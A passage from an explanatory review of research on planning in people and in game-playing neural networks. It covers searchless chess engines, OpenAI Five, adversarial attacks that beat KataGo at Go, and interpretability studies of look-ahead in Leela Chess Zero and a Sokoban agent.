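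Earlier experiments could not separate the theories well, because nearly all the theories choose the bottleneck as a subgoal when a network has an obvious one. Correa and colleagues therefore tested 806 people across 30 networks of eight places, many with no clear bottleneck. After practising trips, participants named a place they would visit on the way or set as a subgoal. Of the theories that derive subgoals from their purpose, the one that counted the effort of searching predicted the answers best, ahead of the theories of Solway and Tomov. Betweenness centrality, a simple measure of how often a place lies on the shortest paths between other places, did better still. It usually gives similar answers to the full calculation of search effort. How people estimate centrality is an open question, but they do not just name the places they have visited most, since visit counts predicted their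 answers less well.

The study's weakness is that it relies on what people say. Its instructions also suggested that setting subgoals might help, so it is better evidence of where people split a task than of whether they would split it unprompted. In 75.4% of cases where several routes were equally short, people had taken one through the subgoal they later named. The rate expected by chance was 70.5%, so the link is small, though statistically reliable.

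Some of the larger steps people take are closer to habits. *Actions, Action Sequences and Habits* fitted flat and hierarchical models to people's choices and found, with about 99% confidence, that the hierarchical family fitted better. In the hierarchical models, a person can select a practised sequence of actions as a single unit, which saves effort but leaves no details to settle later.

### Limits of human planning

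People also cut their searches short in ways that worsen their results. In a task from *Bonsai Trees in Your Head* (Huys, Eshel and colleagues, 2012), participants moved between six boxes on a screen. Each box had two possible moves, and every move won or lost points. Participants had to make between two and eight moves and earn as many points as they could. Some moves carried a large loss of 70, 100 or 140 points, depending on the group.

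People tended to stop evaluating a sequence as soon as they met the large loss. In the 140-point group this did no harm, because an equally good sequence always avoided the loss. People in the other groups still stopped there, and so missed larger gains that lay beyond it. In a short problem they could accept an early loss to reach a bigger reward, but they failed on the same sequence when it came at the end of a longer problem. A model that searched every sequence to the end matched 77% of choices. A model that included the tendency to stop at the large loss, and a learned attraction to boxes that were usually rewarding, matched 91%.

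Limited computation also forces a choice between looking far ahead and replanning often. In *Prospective Optimization with Limited Resources*, each step offered two options, so planning d steps ahead meant comparing 2^d paths, each requiring d additions. Planning four steps ahead took 64 additions, and planning five took 160. In people's behaviour, deeper plans went together with less frequent replanning.

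A machine that keeps searching past a large loss, or replans in full at every step, therefore differs from people in a way that makes it a better planner.

### Signatures to test for in a machine

The most direct sign of human-like planning is the choice of subgoals. Researchers can train a system on a network of places and compare the waypoints it prefers with those that people choose. *Learning to Decompose* reports human-like subgoal preferences in neural networks that learn to traverse graphs. For this test, researchers need networks without an obvious bottleneck, and they must check that the system does not merely favour places it has visited often. A preference for central places also does not show that the system plans through them. Tomov and colleagues' subway test is more demanding. Researchers keep the map the same, change only the practice trips, and check whether the system then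 takes a longer route that crosses fewer clusters. They would still have to rule out habit, as Tomov and colleagues did by showing that the moves people had practised most did not explain their choices.

Pauses at subgoal boundaries are weaker evidence. Correa and colleagues found that people responded more slowly at their subgoals, as they would if they stopped there to plan the next stretch, but the experiment was not designed to measure response times. Boundaries also affect people who are not planning. Tomov and colleagues describe an experiment by Schapiro and others in which 30 people watched a sequence of images and marked its natural breaks, which tended to fall where the sequence moved from one cluster of images to another. So a pause may reflect surprise at entering a new cluster rather than planning. For machines, this measure makes sense only when the amount of computation can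 vary, as it does with the length of a reasoning model's written working. It doesn't apply to an ordinary policy network, which does the same amount of computation for every move.

The remaining signature of human planning is that people leave out irrelevant details. To test a system for this, researchers can follow Ho and colleagues and move an obstacle that has no bearing on the best route, then one that is far from the route but decisive. Only the second change should alter the plan. Any good planner would pass that test, including one that considers every obstacle, so researchers also need to probe the system's internal state. The probe should recover the decisive obstacles more reliably than the irrelevant ones, even when the irrelevant ones are closer to the path. A system with this pattern has simplified its map of the task, though it may still plan over that map one primitive action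 at a time.

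## Taking the search away from game-playing systems

When AlphaZero plays a strong move, this may be due to the search its programmers wrote or to the network it trained. The simplest way to separate the two is to turn off the search and have the program play the move to which the network gives the highest probability.

### Go and chess without look-ahead

In 2017, DeepMind tested AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's immediate predecessor, with and without its tree search. AlphaGo Zero had learned Go purely by playing against itself. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues entered both versions in a tournament with older Go programs, at five seconds a move. The version with search reached an Elo rating of 5,185, while the network alone reached 3,055. A 200-point lead in Elo means about a 75% chance of winning. The 2,130-point gap implies that the network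 alone would win about one game in 200,000, though Elo may not be reliable for gaps this large.

The bare network was still a strong player, rated only 89 points below AlphaGo Fan, the program that used search to beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015. But like AlphaZero's network, it had learned from search which moves to favor.

*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) describes a chess player built from the start to work without search. The researchers took positions from 10 million online games and had Stockfish 16, a leading engine that does search, estimate the chance of winning after each legal move. This produced 15.3 billion estimates, each taking up to 50 milliseconds. They then trained a 270-million-parameter transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict these estimates. To play, it scores every legal move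 in the current position and picks the one with the highest score.

In fast games on the website Lichess, this player reached a rating of 2,895 against people, which is grandmaster territory. Against other programs on the same site it reached only 2,299. Ruoss and colleagues also ran a tournament that included two programs trained by self-play, AlphaZero and its open-source relative Leela Chess Zero. It produced these ratings:

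| Player | Network picks a move directly | Network scores the options | With search (400 simulations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |
| DeepMind's searchless transformer | – | 2,299 | – |

Search added 478 points to the better of AlphaZero's two searchless versions and 440 to Leela's. These gaps can't be compared with the one in Go, because five seconds a move there allowed far more than 400 simulations.

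There are several possible reasons why the network was rated 2,895 against people but 2,299 against programs. People tend to resign lost positions, while programs play on and sometimes avoid losing. Few people on Lichess play against programs, so the two sets of ratings may not be comparable. A chess master who looked at the games also found that the network made occasional tactical mistakes, which programs may exploit more reliably than people do. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) avoids the word "grandmaster" for such networks because online ratings are well above over-the-board ones and nobody has tested the networks in slow games.

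The searchless player also had some help from Stockfish. In training, every position with a forced checkmate counted as a 100% chance of winning, so the network's training did not distinguish mate in three moves from mate in five. The network also had no memory of its earlier moves, so it could switch from one winning line to another and never finish the game. The researchers therefore had Stockfish choose the move whenever the network's five best moves all scored above 99% and Stockfish also rated them as winning. A person who has seen a mate in three usually plays it, whereas the network judged each position afresh, with no plan to follow.

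Searchless networks have improved since. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained one on games that Leela had played with search. Its rating is 2,374 when it processes the current position once and 2,466 when it scores the position after each legal move. The DeepMind transformer's rating is fixed at 2,299 on the same scale.

### Calculation compressed into judgement

A strong searchless player shows that good moves do not always require look-ahead during play. The look-ahead took place earlier, in Stockfish or in Leela's training games, and the network learned to predict its results. Ruoss and colleagues call this amortized planning, by analogy with spreading a one-time business cost over many years. Only 1.33% of the starting positions in their puzzle test appeared in the training data, so stored positions cannot explain the network's playing strength, and it must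 have learned something that carries over to new positions.

The network might have learned to recognise patterns that usually lead to a win, much as a chess master recognises chunks, or its layers might carry out a small search between input and output. Ratings can't distinguish these possibilities. Ruoss and colleagues found that networks with more layers did better up to about 16 layers and then stopped improving, which fits either account.

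The compression starts to fail on longer problems. Miłosz and colleagues tested Monroe and colleagues' network on positions with a forced mate, and counted a position as solved only if every move it made kept the mate. The network solved 99.9% of mates in one move, 98.8% in two, 92.6% in three, 77.2% in four and 58.0% in five.

Solve rates fall partly because longer problems offer more chances to go wrong, but the first move also gets harder to find. After a correct first move in a mate in five, a mate in four remains. If these remaining problems are about as hard as the other mates in four, the network finds the first move in roughly 58.0 / 77.2, or 75%, of cases. The same calculation gives 99% for mates in two. A learned judgement that replaces calculation only up to a certain depth would produce this pattern. Stockfish, with 1.5 seconds of search per position, solved all 10,000 puzzles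 in Ruoss and colleagues' test, though most of those were probably shorter.

However, puzzle scores are a poor measure of planning over a whole game. When Miłosz and colleagues trained the network further on puzzles alone, its accuracy on a set of 100,000 puzzles rose from 93.9% to 96.8%, but its playing strength fell by 258 points. The extra training made it better at finding a decisive move where one exists and worse at the rest of chess.

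### Unfamiliar positions and rules

If a network has compressed the results of many searches, it should do worse on positions unlike any those searches covered. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, tested this on a 270-million-parameter network they trained to copy Stockfish's best moves. The network was free to choose illegal moves. They removed from the training data every position that can arise only when a pawn turns into another piece, such as one with three white queens.

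All of the network's moves were legal on familiar positions, compared with 97.2% on positions with too many pieces of one kind and 90.2% on bizarre boards with up to four white rooks and fifteen white knights. The quality of the moves fell more sharply. The network chose Stockfish's top move in 56.3% of ordinary test positions, 30.5% of positions with extra pieces and 2.0% of the bizarre boards. This measure understates quality when a position has many good moves, but on the bizarre boards the network's move was among Stockfish's ten best only 13.8% of the time.

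Whole games show the same split between rules and strategy. Mészáros and colleagues played the network against five deliberately weakened versions of Stockfish, first in ordinary chess and then in Chess960, which shuffles the pieces on the back rank. The network came third of six in ordinary chess and fifth in Chess960, where it was about 230 points weaker against the same opponents. It came last in Horde, where White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black must capture everything. It still won 76 of its 250 games as Black, although it had never trained on games where the aim was to capture everything.

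Against opponents on Lichess, the network no longer did worse in Chess960, with a rating of 1,571 compared with 1,550 in ordinary chess. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that Stockfish searches equally well from any starting position, while people also lose their memorised openings when the pieces are shuffled. The comparison is loose because the researchers had little control over who the network played. The network was far weaker than the one Ruoss and colleagues built, and a stronger one might adapt better.

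Poor play in a new variant therefore does not make a network unlike people. It suggests that much of the network's strategic skill depends on familiar positions, whereas a plan made of abstract steps should carry over to any position where those steps still work.

### Twenty thousand steps without a hierarchy

The agent OpenAI Five played the video game Dota 2 without search or a built-in hierarchy of actions. In Dota 2, two teams of five heroes each try to destroy a building in the other's base, and a game lasts about 45 minutes. The agent chose an action every fourth frame, which came to some 20,000 steps per game, compared with around 80 moves in a chess game.

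In June 2018, OpenAI (2018) wrote that reinforcement-learning researchers, including its own, had generally believed that such long time horizons would require fundamental advances like hierarchical reinforcement learning. Its results suggested that researchers had underestimated existing methods. The following April, OpenAI Five beat the world champions, OG, two games to none.

The horizon depends on the discount factor γ, by which each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight. At 30 frames per second, one step of OpenAI Five lasted 0.133 seconds. The weight falls by half after about

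0.69 / (1 − γ) steps.

With γ at 0.998, a reward counts for half its full value when it is about 346 steps, or 46 seconds, away. OpenAI raised γ to 0.9997 during training, which extended that delay to about 2,310 steps, or five minutes. Destroying an enemy tower five minutes from now then counts for half its full value, up from about 1%.

Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define the horizon as the length of one step divided by 1 − γ, where γ is the discount factor. When they continued training a skilled agent with longer horizons, its win rate kept rising, though by less each time, up to the longest horizon they tried (between 6 and 12 minutes). Even with a 12-minute horizon, a reward 45 minutes away counts for only about 2% of its value, so the team also rewarded intermediate successes such as collecting resources.

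A long horizon means that distant rewards influence training, but the agent doesn't necessarily predict them while it plays. During training, the network learns to estimate how much reward will follow from each situation. If five heroes standing near a weak tower often leads to its destruction, the network learns a high estimate for that situation, then for the situations that tend to come before it, and so on backwards. An agent trained this way can walk towards the tower minutes in advance because walking there has led to reward in similar situations. It doesn't need to represent "destroy the tower" as a step with details to fill in later.

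OpenAI Five's play looked strategic. It repeatedly gave up its own safest part of the map to control the enemy's safe area, a tactic that professional players had adopted only a few years earlier. It also gave up short-term gold to group its heroes for attacks on towers. OpenAI took such choices as a sign that the system was optimising over a long horizon. That conclusion is reasonable, but it does not rule out a policy that only reacts.

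People also supplied some of the structure. Hand-written rules set the order in which heroes bought items and abilities, and only 17 of the game's 117 heroes were available. For part of each training game, the system assigned heroes at random to areas of the map and penalised them for leaving. In four days of public play, OpenAI Five won 99.4% of 7,257 games, a figure that includes 3,140 games abandoned by human teams. Without those, it still won 99.0%.

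In *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019) looked for plans inside the agent by training small networks to predict coming events from its memory, such as which enemy building a hero would attack. The predictions were often right 30 to 90 seconds ahead. In one game against OG, the networks predicted an attack on a tower, but the prediction changed when an enemy hero arrived to defend it. Raiman and colleagues concluded that the agent had developed goals and representations of large-scale actions without any built-in hierarchy.

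This meets at most part of the first item on the checklist, that a plan exists before the action. The same method also predicted which buildings the enemy would attack, and those attacks were not part of the agent's own plan. The agent's memory may therefore hold forecasts of how the game will go, including what the agent itself will do. The prediction changed when a defender arrived, but that could reflect a revised forecast as well as a revised plan. Telling these apart would require changing the supposed goal in the agent's memory and seeing whether the heroes went somewhere else, which Raiman and colleagues did not do.

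### Chess concepts that grandmasters could learn

A network's quick judgements may contain general ideas even if it does not plan with large steps. AlphaZero learned chess without seeing any human games, yet McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, could read many human chess concepts from its internal activity.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched for concepts that people did not already have. They compared lines of play that AlphaZero's search chose with lines it rejected, and treated patterns of network activity that separated the two as candidate concepts. They kept only candidates that another network could learn from examples (the teaching test) and that AlphaZero's games expressed better than human games did (the novelty test).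 According to the paper's 2023 preprint, the teaching test removed 97.6% of candidates and the novelty test removed 27.1% of the rest, leaving fewer than one in fifty.

The team turned the surviving concepts into chess puzzles and gave them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, to see whether people could learn the concepts. A Lichess article, *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, names the players as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. They tried some puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions to others and then tried new ones. All four did better after studying the solutions.

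Schut and colleagues call the study preliminary and its result a proof of concept. With four players, practice or differences between the sets of puzzles could explain some of the improvement. The filtering also selected for concepts that were easy to teach, so the concepts that remained are weak evidence of what most of AlphaZero's knowledge is like.

If the result holds, AlphaZero has general knowledge that players can use in positions they haven't seen. But having this knowledge does not amount to planning with abstract actions. The concepts distinguish good continuations from bad ones, so they may influence only AlphaZero's heuristic, while each step in its search tree remains a single chess move. A player who has learned such a concept might use it as a goal and look for moves that achieve it, which AlphaZero's search cannot do.

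### The ring that Go programs overlook

KataGo, an open-source Go program modeled on AlphaGo Zero, plays far better than any person. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent solely to beat KataGo that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at superhuman settings.

In Go, a connected group of stones is captured once it has no empty points next to it. The attacker lets KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group and then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it's too late to save it. The attack could succeed even when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method and beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

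More search helps less than expected, probably because the network guides the search. While the network rates the ring as safe, the search is unlikely to follow the long series of quiet moves that leads to its capture. A person can treat "surround the ring" as one step and count its remaining empty points, whatever its shape. AlphaGo Zero had a similar gap for much of its training. Silver and colleagues report that it was slow to learn ladders, which are chases that can run across the whole board and are among the first things human beginners learn.

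KataGo's developer tried to fix this weakness by training it on positions from the attacks. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that, after further training, a new version of the attack won 65% of games against the KataGo of December 2023, which was examining 4,096 positions per move. The developer added more positions in February 2024. Another version of the attack, with a larger, oblong ring, then won 56% of games against the KataGo of May 2024, which was examining 65,536 positions per move. The defence lowered the success rate, but KataGo did not learn a rule that held for rings of every shape. The attacks also differed in the pattern of stones inside the ring, which has little effect on the right move and which people handle easily.

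One reply is that people have blind spots too. In the experiment by Huys and colleagues, for example, they failed to look beyond a large loss. The contest was also uneven, because the attacker could practise against a frozen copy of KataGo for as long as it needed. Nobody can search for a grandmaster's weaknesses this way, so people may have equally serious flaws that no one has found.

This reply makes it hard to argue that a system lacks human-like concepts just because a strange strategy beats it. It is a weaker explanation of why the weakness survived retraining. A person who understands how a ring was captured can watch for the same danger in a ring of another shape. KataGo had trained on many examples and still lost more than half its games to a new variation.

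## Finding plans inside networks that play chess and Sokoban

Ratings cannot show whether a chess network that plays without search looks ahead, so researchers have started to examine the inner workings of such networks. They have made the most progress with Leela Chess Zero and with a small network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban.

### Reading a network and interfering with it

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which turns one set of numbers, called activations, into another. To build a probe that predicts, for example, the square a player will move to two turns later, researchers record activations from thousands of positions, train the probe on some of them and test it on the rest.

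A probe can succeed even if the network never computed the fact, because if the activations contain a plain copy of the board, the probe may compute the fact from that copy. Researchers therefore train a second probe on the raw input, or on the activations of an untrained copy of the network, and check how much better the first probe does.

Even if the network computes the fact, it may not use it. To show that it does, researchers have to change the activations and check whether the network's behaviour changes to match, as Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) explain in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*.

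Researchers change a network's activity in three main ways. Activation patching replaces part of the activity with activity from another input. Ablation removes part of it, usually by setting it to zero. Steering adds a pattern, often one that a probe has learned. For example, if a probe has learned the pattern for "the player will never enter this square", researchers can add that pattern at a square and see whether the player then avoids it.

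Each method can mislead. Any large enough change can break a network, so a drop in performance means little unless similar changes elsewhere do less harm. Patching one place at a time can also miss information spread over several places, as Cruz (2025) points out in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*.

### What Leela computes before it moves

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied Leela's policy network with search switched off. The network has 15 layers and 109 million parameters, and it assigns a probability to every legal move in a single forward pass. Without search, it is rated over 2,600 on Lichess.

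Leela's design makes it unusually easy to examine. It keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can examine what information it holds at a particular square, such as h4. Components called attention heads pass information between squares. Each head has a table of 64 × 64, or 4,096, weights that set how much each square takes in from every other. The probability of a move depends on the final activations at only two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one it lands on. Jenner and colleagues guessed that Leela would also store information about future moves at the squares those moves involve.

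The researchers started from 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move. In one, White gives up a knight on g6, a black pawn has to take it, and White's rook then moves to h4 with checkmate, which is the third move counting both players. They discarded every puzzle that a smaller, weaker version of Leela could solve, because simple pattern recognition might be enough for those. They also discarded puzzles that Leela itself failed, since there would be no reason to expect it to represent the right continuation. That left 22,500 puzzles.

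This selection picks out positions where look-ahead is especially likely, so the experiments do not show how often Leela looks ahead in ordinary play. It also favours sacrifices. In 83% of the remaining puzzles, compared with 47% of the original set, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because it captures the piece that has just moved there. The effects were weaker in the other puzzles.

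For the patching experiment, the researchers made small random changes to each board, such as adding or removing a piece. They kept changes that strongly affected Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's. Then they ran Leela on the original board, replaced its activations at one square in one layer with those from the changed board, and measured the effect on the log odds of the correct move. The log odds of a move with probability p are

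ln( p / (1 − p) ),

so a probability of 50% has log odds of 0.

Patching the square where the third move lands, h4 in the example, lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average in layer 10, enough to cut a move's probability from 50% to 13%. Leaving out the changed square and the landing squares of the first and third moves, the most influential of the other 61 squares in each puzzle lowered the log odds by 0.55 on average, enough to cut the probability from 50% to 37%. Activity at a square that White will not use until the next turn therefore strongly affects the move White makes now.

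The important square also changes from layer to layer. In early layers it is the square with the changed piece, in middle layers the third move's landing square, and in late layers the first move's landing square. An attention head called L12H12 (head 12 in layer 12) helps explain the last shift, because it often carries information from the third move's landing square to the first's. When the researchers set the attention weight linking those two squares to zero, the log odds of the correct move fell by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, enough to lower a move's probability from 50% to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect. In most puzzles, though, cutting this connection lowered the log odds by less than 1.5, so it cannot be the only route.

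Another experiment gives stronger evidence that Leela works out the consequences of moves. The researchers found 78 heads whose weights follow the legal moves of knights, bishops or rooks. When the third move was a rook move, they blocked the rook heads from carrying information out of the square where the rook would land, which should keep Leela from registering what the rook would do there. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

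Finally, the researchers trained a probe to predict the third move's landing square when given the first's. It was right 92% of the time after layer 12, compared with 15% on an untrained copy of Leela. Such a high score was possible because each puzzle had one best line and Leela had solved them all.

These results are consistent, and two of the three kinds of evidence come from interventions. But Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play per puzzle. They did not test whether Leela compares several lines, as a search would, and they could not describe the procedure it uses.

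### How far Leela looks, and when the result gets lost

Cruz extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves, which are the player's third and fourth. The probe gets less accurate for moves further ahead. At the seventh move its accuracy is low but still higher than that of a probe on an untrained network. Cruz puts the limit of Leela's look-ahead at about seven moves.

Cruz also tested 609 puzzles in which Leela gave two first moves roughly equal chances. Disrupting the square where the third move of one line would land often made Leela more likely to choose the other line. This suggests that the network compares at least two lines.

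However, the results depend heavily on the type of position. L12H12 matters most when the opponent captures on the square the player has just moved to, and more when the line ends in checkmate. In some longer lines without checkmate, a different head does similar work. Patching the fifth move's square has a strong effect in some types of puzzle and almost none in others. L12H12 responds to the same arrangement of squares whether it occurs in moves one to three or moves three to five. This could be a reusable step of calculation or a detector for a common tactical trick. Cruz concludes that we cannot tell from this evidence whether the network is truly planning or doing sophisticated pattern matching.

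A later study of a newer Leela network, *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026), gives a reason for caution. The researchers broke the network's activity down into thousands of features, many of which match a chess idea such as "a square the opponent's rook defends". For each of the network's top two moves, they listed the 100 features with the most influence. On average, only 7% of the features on the combined lists appeared on both, so the network seems to process candidate moves largely in parallel.

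In the position the researchers examined most closely, White could checkmate immediately by taking a pawn with the queen. The network gave this move a probability of 28.8% and gave another move, a pawn capture, 35.8%. When the researchers removed one of White's own pawns that played no part in the checkmate, the probability of the checkmate rose to 91.7%. A program that tried each legal move and checked for checkmate could not make this mistake. This is only one position, but it shows that whatever look-ahead the network does is not a systematic search, even one move deep.

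Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found that Leela can also work out the right move and then not play it. They used the logit lens, which shows which move the network would choose if it stopped after a given layer. In many puzzles, a middle layer favoured the winning move but the final layer did not. Using selection rules like those of Jenner and colleagues, they collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solved.

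The network still showed signs of look-ahead on the forgotten puzzles. Patching the third move's landing square had an outsized effect, and a probe could read the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. But 87% of the forgotten solutions involved a sacrifice, and in 68% of cases the network replaced the winning move with a quiet one. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the network had learned to prefer safe play. When they steered it in layer 13 to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

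The steering succeeded partly because bold moves are often right in puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it recovered 62.4% of the forgotten ones, but it also solved 34.4% of those that no layer had solved before and made the network fail 129 that it had previously solved. The large gap between 62.4% and 34.4% still supports Sandmann and colleagues' account, in which Leela's look-ahead influences its choice but other learned preferences can outweigh it.

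### Sokoban, where mistakes can be permanent

In Sokoban, a player walks around a warehouse and pushes boxes onto marked targets. Each primitive action is a move of one square up, down, left or right. Walking into a box pushes it one square if the square behind it is free. The player cannot pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there, and the level is lost unless the corner is a target. Even pushing a box onto a target can be a mistake if it then blocks the way for another box. The levels in these studies have four boxes and four targets on an eight-by-eight floor, and a player can make a level unsolvable many moves before the problem becomes obvious.

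In 2019, Guez and colleagues introduced the agent that all these studies examine. It is model-free, and it receives a small penalty for each step, a point for each box on a target and ten points for finishing the level. Its memory is laid out like the board, with three layers that each store 32 numbers for every square. The network updates these layers three times before each action, and in each update a layer combines information from each square and its immediate neighbours. The memory carries over from one action to the next, so the network can keep working on a problem.

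Agents of this kind do better at Sokoban than MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that learns a world model and searches with it. They also benefit from test-time compute, solving more levels when researchers hold them still at the start of each one. Taufeeque and colleagues found a 4.7% gain from six of these thinking steps, though the gain shrank slightly beyond sixteen. In levels that the agent solved only with the extra time, it placed its first box about four steps too early without that time.

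The 2024 study also found that the agent takes extra time without being forced to. It sometimes walks in a circle near the start of a level without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward. Forcing the agent to take six thinking steps removed about 75% of these early circles. When the researchers retrained the agent with a low-penalty option to stand still, it replaced many of the circles with standing still.

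Guez and colleagues took the fact that thinking time helped as a sign of internal planning. But extra updates could also help a network that forms no plan, for instance by giving information time to spread across the board.

### Arrows on the squares

Bush and colleagues looked for the plan itself, using the first three items of the checklist. They guessed that the network would record, for each square, the direction from which the player will next enter it and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Each has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never.

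Bush and colleagues' probe for each fact reads only the 32 numbers that one layer stores for one square, so it has 160 weights and little capacity to compute the answer itself. It did far better than a probe that read the raw board. When they drew the probe's answers for all squares as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected routes from the boxes to the targets, sometimes with an arrow missing.

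The researchers also watched these routes form. Arrows spread forward from boxes and backward from targets until they met, with several routes growing at once. In some levels, the arrows first traced an obvious route that would not work, then switched to a longer one. The researchers take this switching as evidence that the network evaluates its plans, but they show it only in selected examples. In a broader test on 1,000 levels, they held the agent still for five steps, or fifteen updates, and the arrows came to match its later moves more closely. The agent also began to benefit from thinking time at about the point in training when the arrows became easy to read.

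To test whether the arrows cause the behaviour, the researchers built levels with a short route and a long one. In some levels the agent could take either route to the area with the boxes, and in others a box could take either route to its target. They steered the network by adding the pattern for "never" along the short route and the pattern for the correct direction at the start of the long one. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. There were 200 levels of each kind, made from 25 designs in eight orientations.

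| Layer steered | Player takes long route | Same, with random patterns | Box takes long route | Same, with random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The researchers repeated the "never" signal at every step, so it may have worked partly by blocking the short route rather than by giving the agent a new plan. But they stopped the direction signal once the agent had acted on it, and the agent completed the rest of the long route itself. In the examples they show, the arrows also changed along the whole route.

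In a 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues tried a harder version on about 24,000 cases from difficult standard levels. They steered the network to push a box in a different direction from the one it had planned, and succeeded 49.3% of the time on average. Many of the failures were pushes that would have trapped the box. In 82.5% of cases, steering worked for at least one other direction. Once they stopped steering, the agent usually formed a better plan and followed it. The same probe could predict at least 90% of box moves fifty steps in advance.

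### How the network builds a route

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) went further in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* and traced the plan to the network's individual weights. The network's memory consists of 96 channels, each of which holds one number per square. The researchers inspected all of them and found that 59, which they call path channels, record future movements. In a "box right" channel, for example, a high value at a square means that a box there will move right.

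To test this reading, they erased what the path channels had stored from earlier steps, so that the network had to recompute those channels from the current board alone. The share of levels solved fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% when they erased the other 37 channels. The number of channels doesn't fully explain the difference, because erasing a random 37 of the path channels still lowered the share by 41.3%.

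The network builds a route in four stages, which overlap in time:

1. **Start.** Weights that respond to boxes and targets switch on the path channels next to them.
2. **Extend.** Small grids of weights, called kernels, carry the activity one square further in the same direction. Some extend routes forward from boxes and others extend them backward from targets. Weaker kernels turn corners, so a route tends to run straight until something stops it.
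3. **Prune.** Walls produce negative values. The same kernels carry these back along the route and erase its last few squares, which lets another route grow.
4. **Choose.** Where two directions compete at a square, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins.

The researchers confirmed several of these stages by interfering with them. When they made the negative values at a wall positive, the network drew its route through the wall. When they cut the connections between two competing directions, both routes stayed active. They also found path channels and similar kernels in four more networks they had trained separately.

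The kernels record where each push would move a box, which is part of what a world model does, although nobody gave the agent a world model. It is less clear whether the whole process is a search. Bush and colleagues say it resembles a search from both ends. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues found no estimate of each plan's value, so they concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not generate several plans and pick the one with the highest predicted value.

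The later study found that routes compete, but not on length. In one level, the researchers gave the network a 13-square route and a 7-square route to start from, each with two squares left to complete. The network chose the longer one because the activity representing that route reached the target more strongly. It normally finds short routes only because they take fewer updates to complete, whereas A* explicitly compares path lengths.

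Taufeeque and colleagues also used their knowledge of the mechanism to repair a failure. The agent had trained only on boards of 10 by 10 squares, including the outer walls. On a 40-by-40 board, its planned routes faded after 10 to 15 squares, before they could connect. The researchers multiplied the weights that maintain and extend the routes by a constant, and the agent solved the level. They give the constant as 1.4 in the main text but as 1.2 in the appendix, where they report that 1.4 leaves the plan stuck in a loop. They also had to replace the last part of the network, which turns plans into actions, because it accepts only the original board size. The repair is still good evidence for their account, because it follows from their explanation of how routes grow.

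### One push at a time

Both networks represent later moves before making them, and changing that representation changes their behaviour. The evidence is stronger for Sokoban, where researchers have traced whole routes, seen the network drop blocked ones and found weights that carry out this process. In chess, they have found important squares and connections but no complete procedure, and the network sometimes overrides the result of its look-ahead. Still, Leela shows that a network can do some look-ahead in a single pass, without written-out reasoning or an external search.

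The evidence doesn't show that either network meets the fourth item on the checklist, that a plan contains abstract steps. Everything the researchers found in Leela concerns single chess moves and the squares they land on. Each arrow in the Sokoban network stands for a single push or a single step. Some path channels specialise in pushes that are 10 to 50 steps away, which lets the network plan two different pushes from the same square at different times. But these channels still store one push from one square, so even a long plan of this kind is flat.

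A natural abstract action in Sokoban would be to "take this box to that target" without specifying the route. Taufeeque and colleagues came close to testing for this in 2024, when they trained probes to predict the next box and the next target. The probes had some success, scoring 74 and 54 out of 100 on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with 86 for the direction of box pushes. But steering with them changed the agent's actions as intended only about 5% of the time, compared with 49% for push directions. The network may have no record of where a box is going apart from the push directions that lead there.

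That is weak evidence that the network has no such goal, because it could store one in a form that these probes cannot alter. The 2025 study does not rule one out either. The agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, moves a second and then returns to the first, which saves walking. The researchers cannot explain how it decides to switch. This decision would be a good place to look for larger steps, because it concerns whole deliveries rather than single squares. The researchers also could not interpret 21 of the 96 channels, although erasing the channels outside the plan did much less damage.

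The best candidate for an abstract step is a modest one, the push of a box. To push a box right, the player must first get to its left side, and there may be many ways to walk there. A plan made of pushes doesn't specify which route to take. According to Taufeeque and colleagues, the network has separate channels for boxes and for the player. The player's channels copy the planned pushes and then add the walking routes to the boxes. The network therefore seems to work out some details of its plan in a second set of channels, which is a small step towards a hierarchy.

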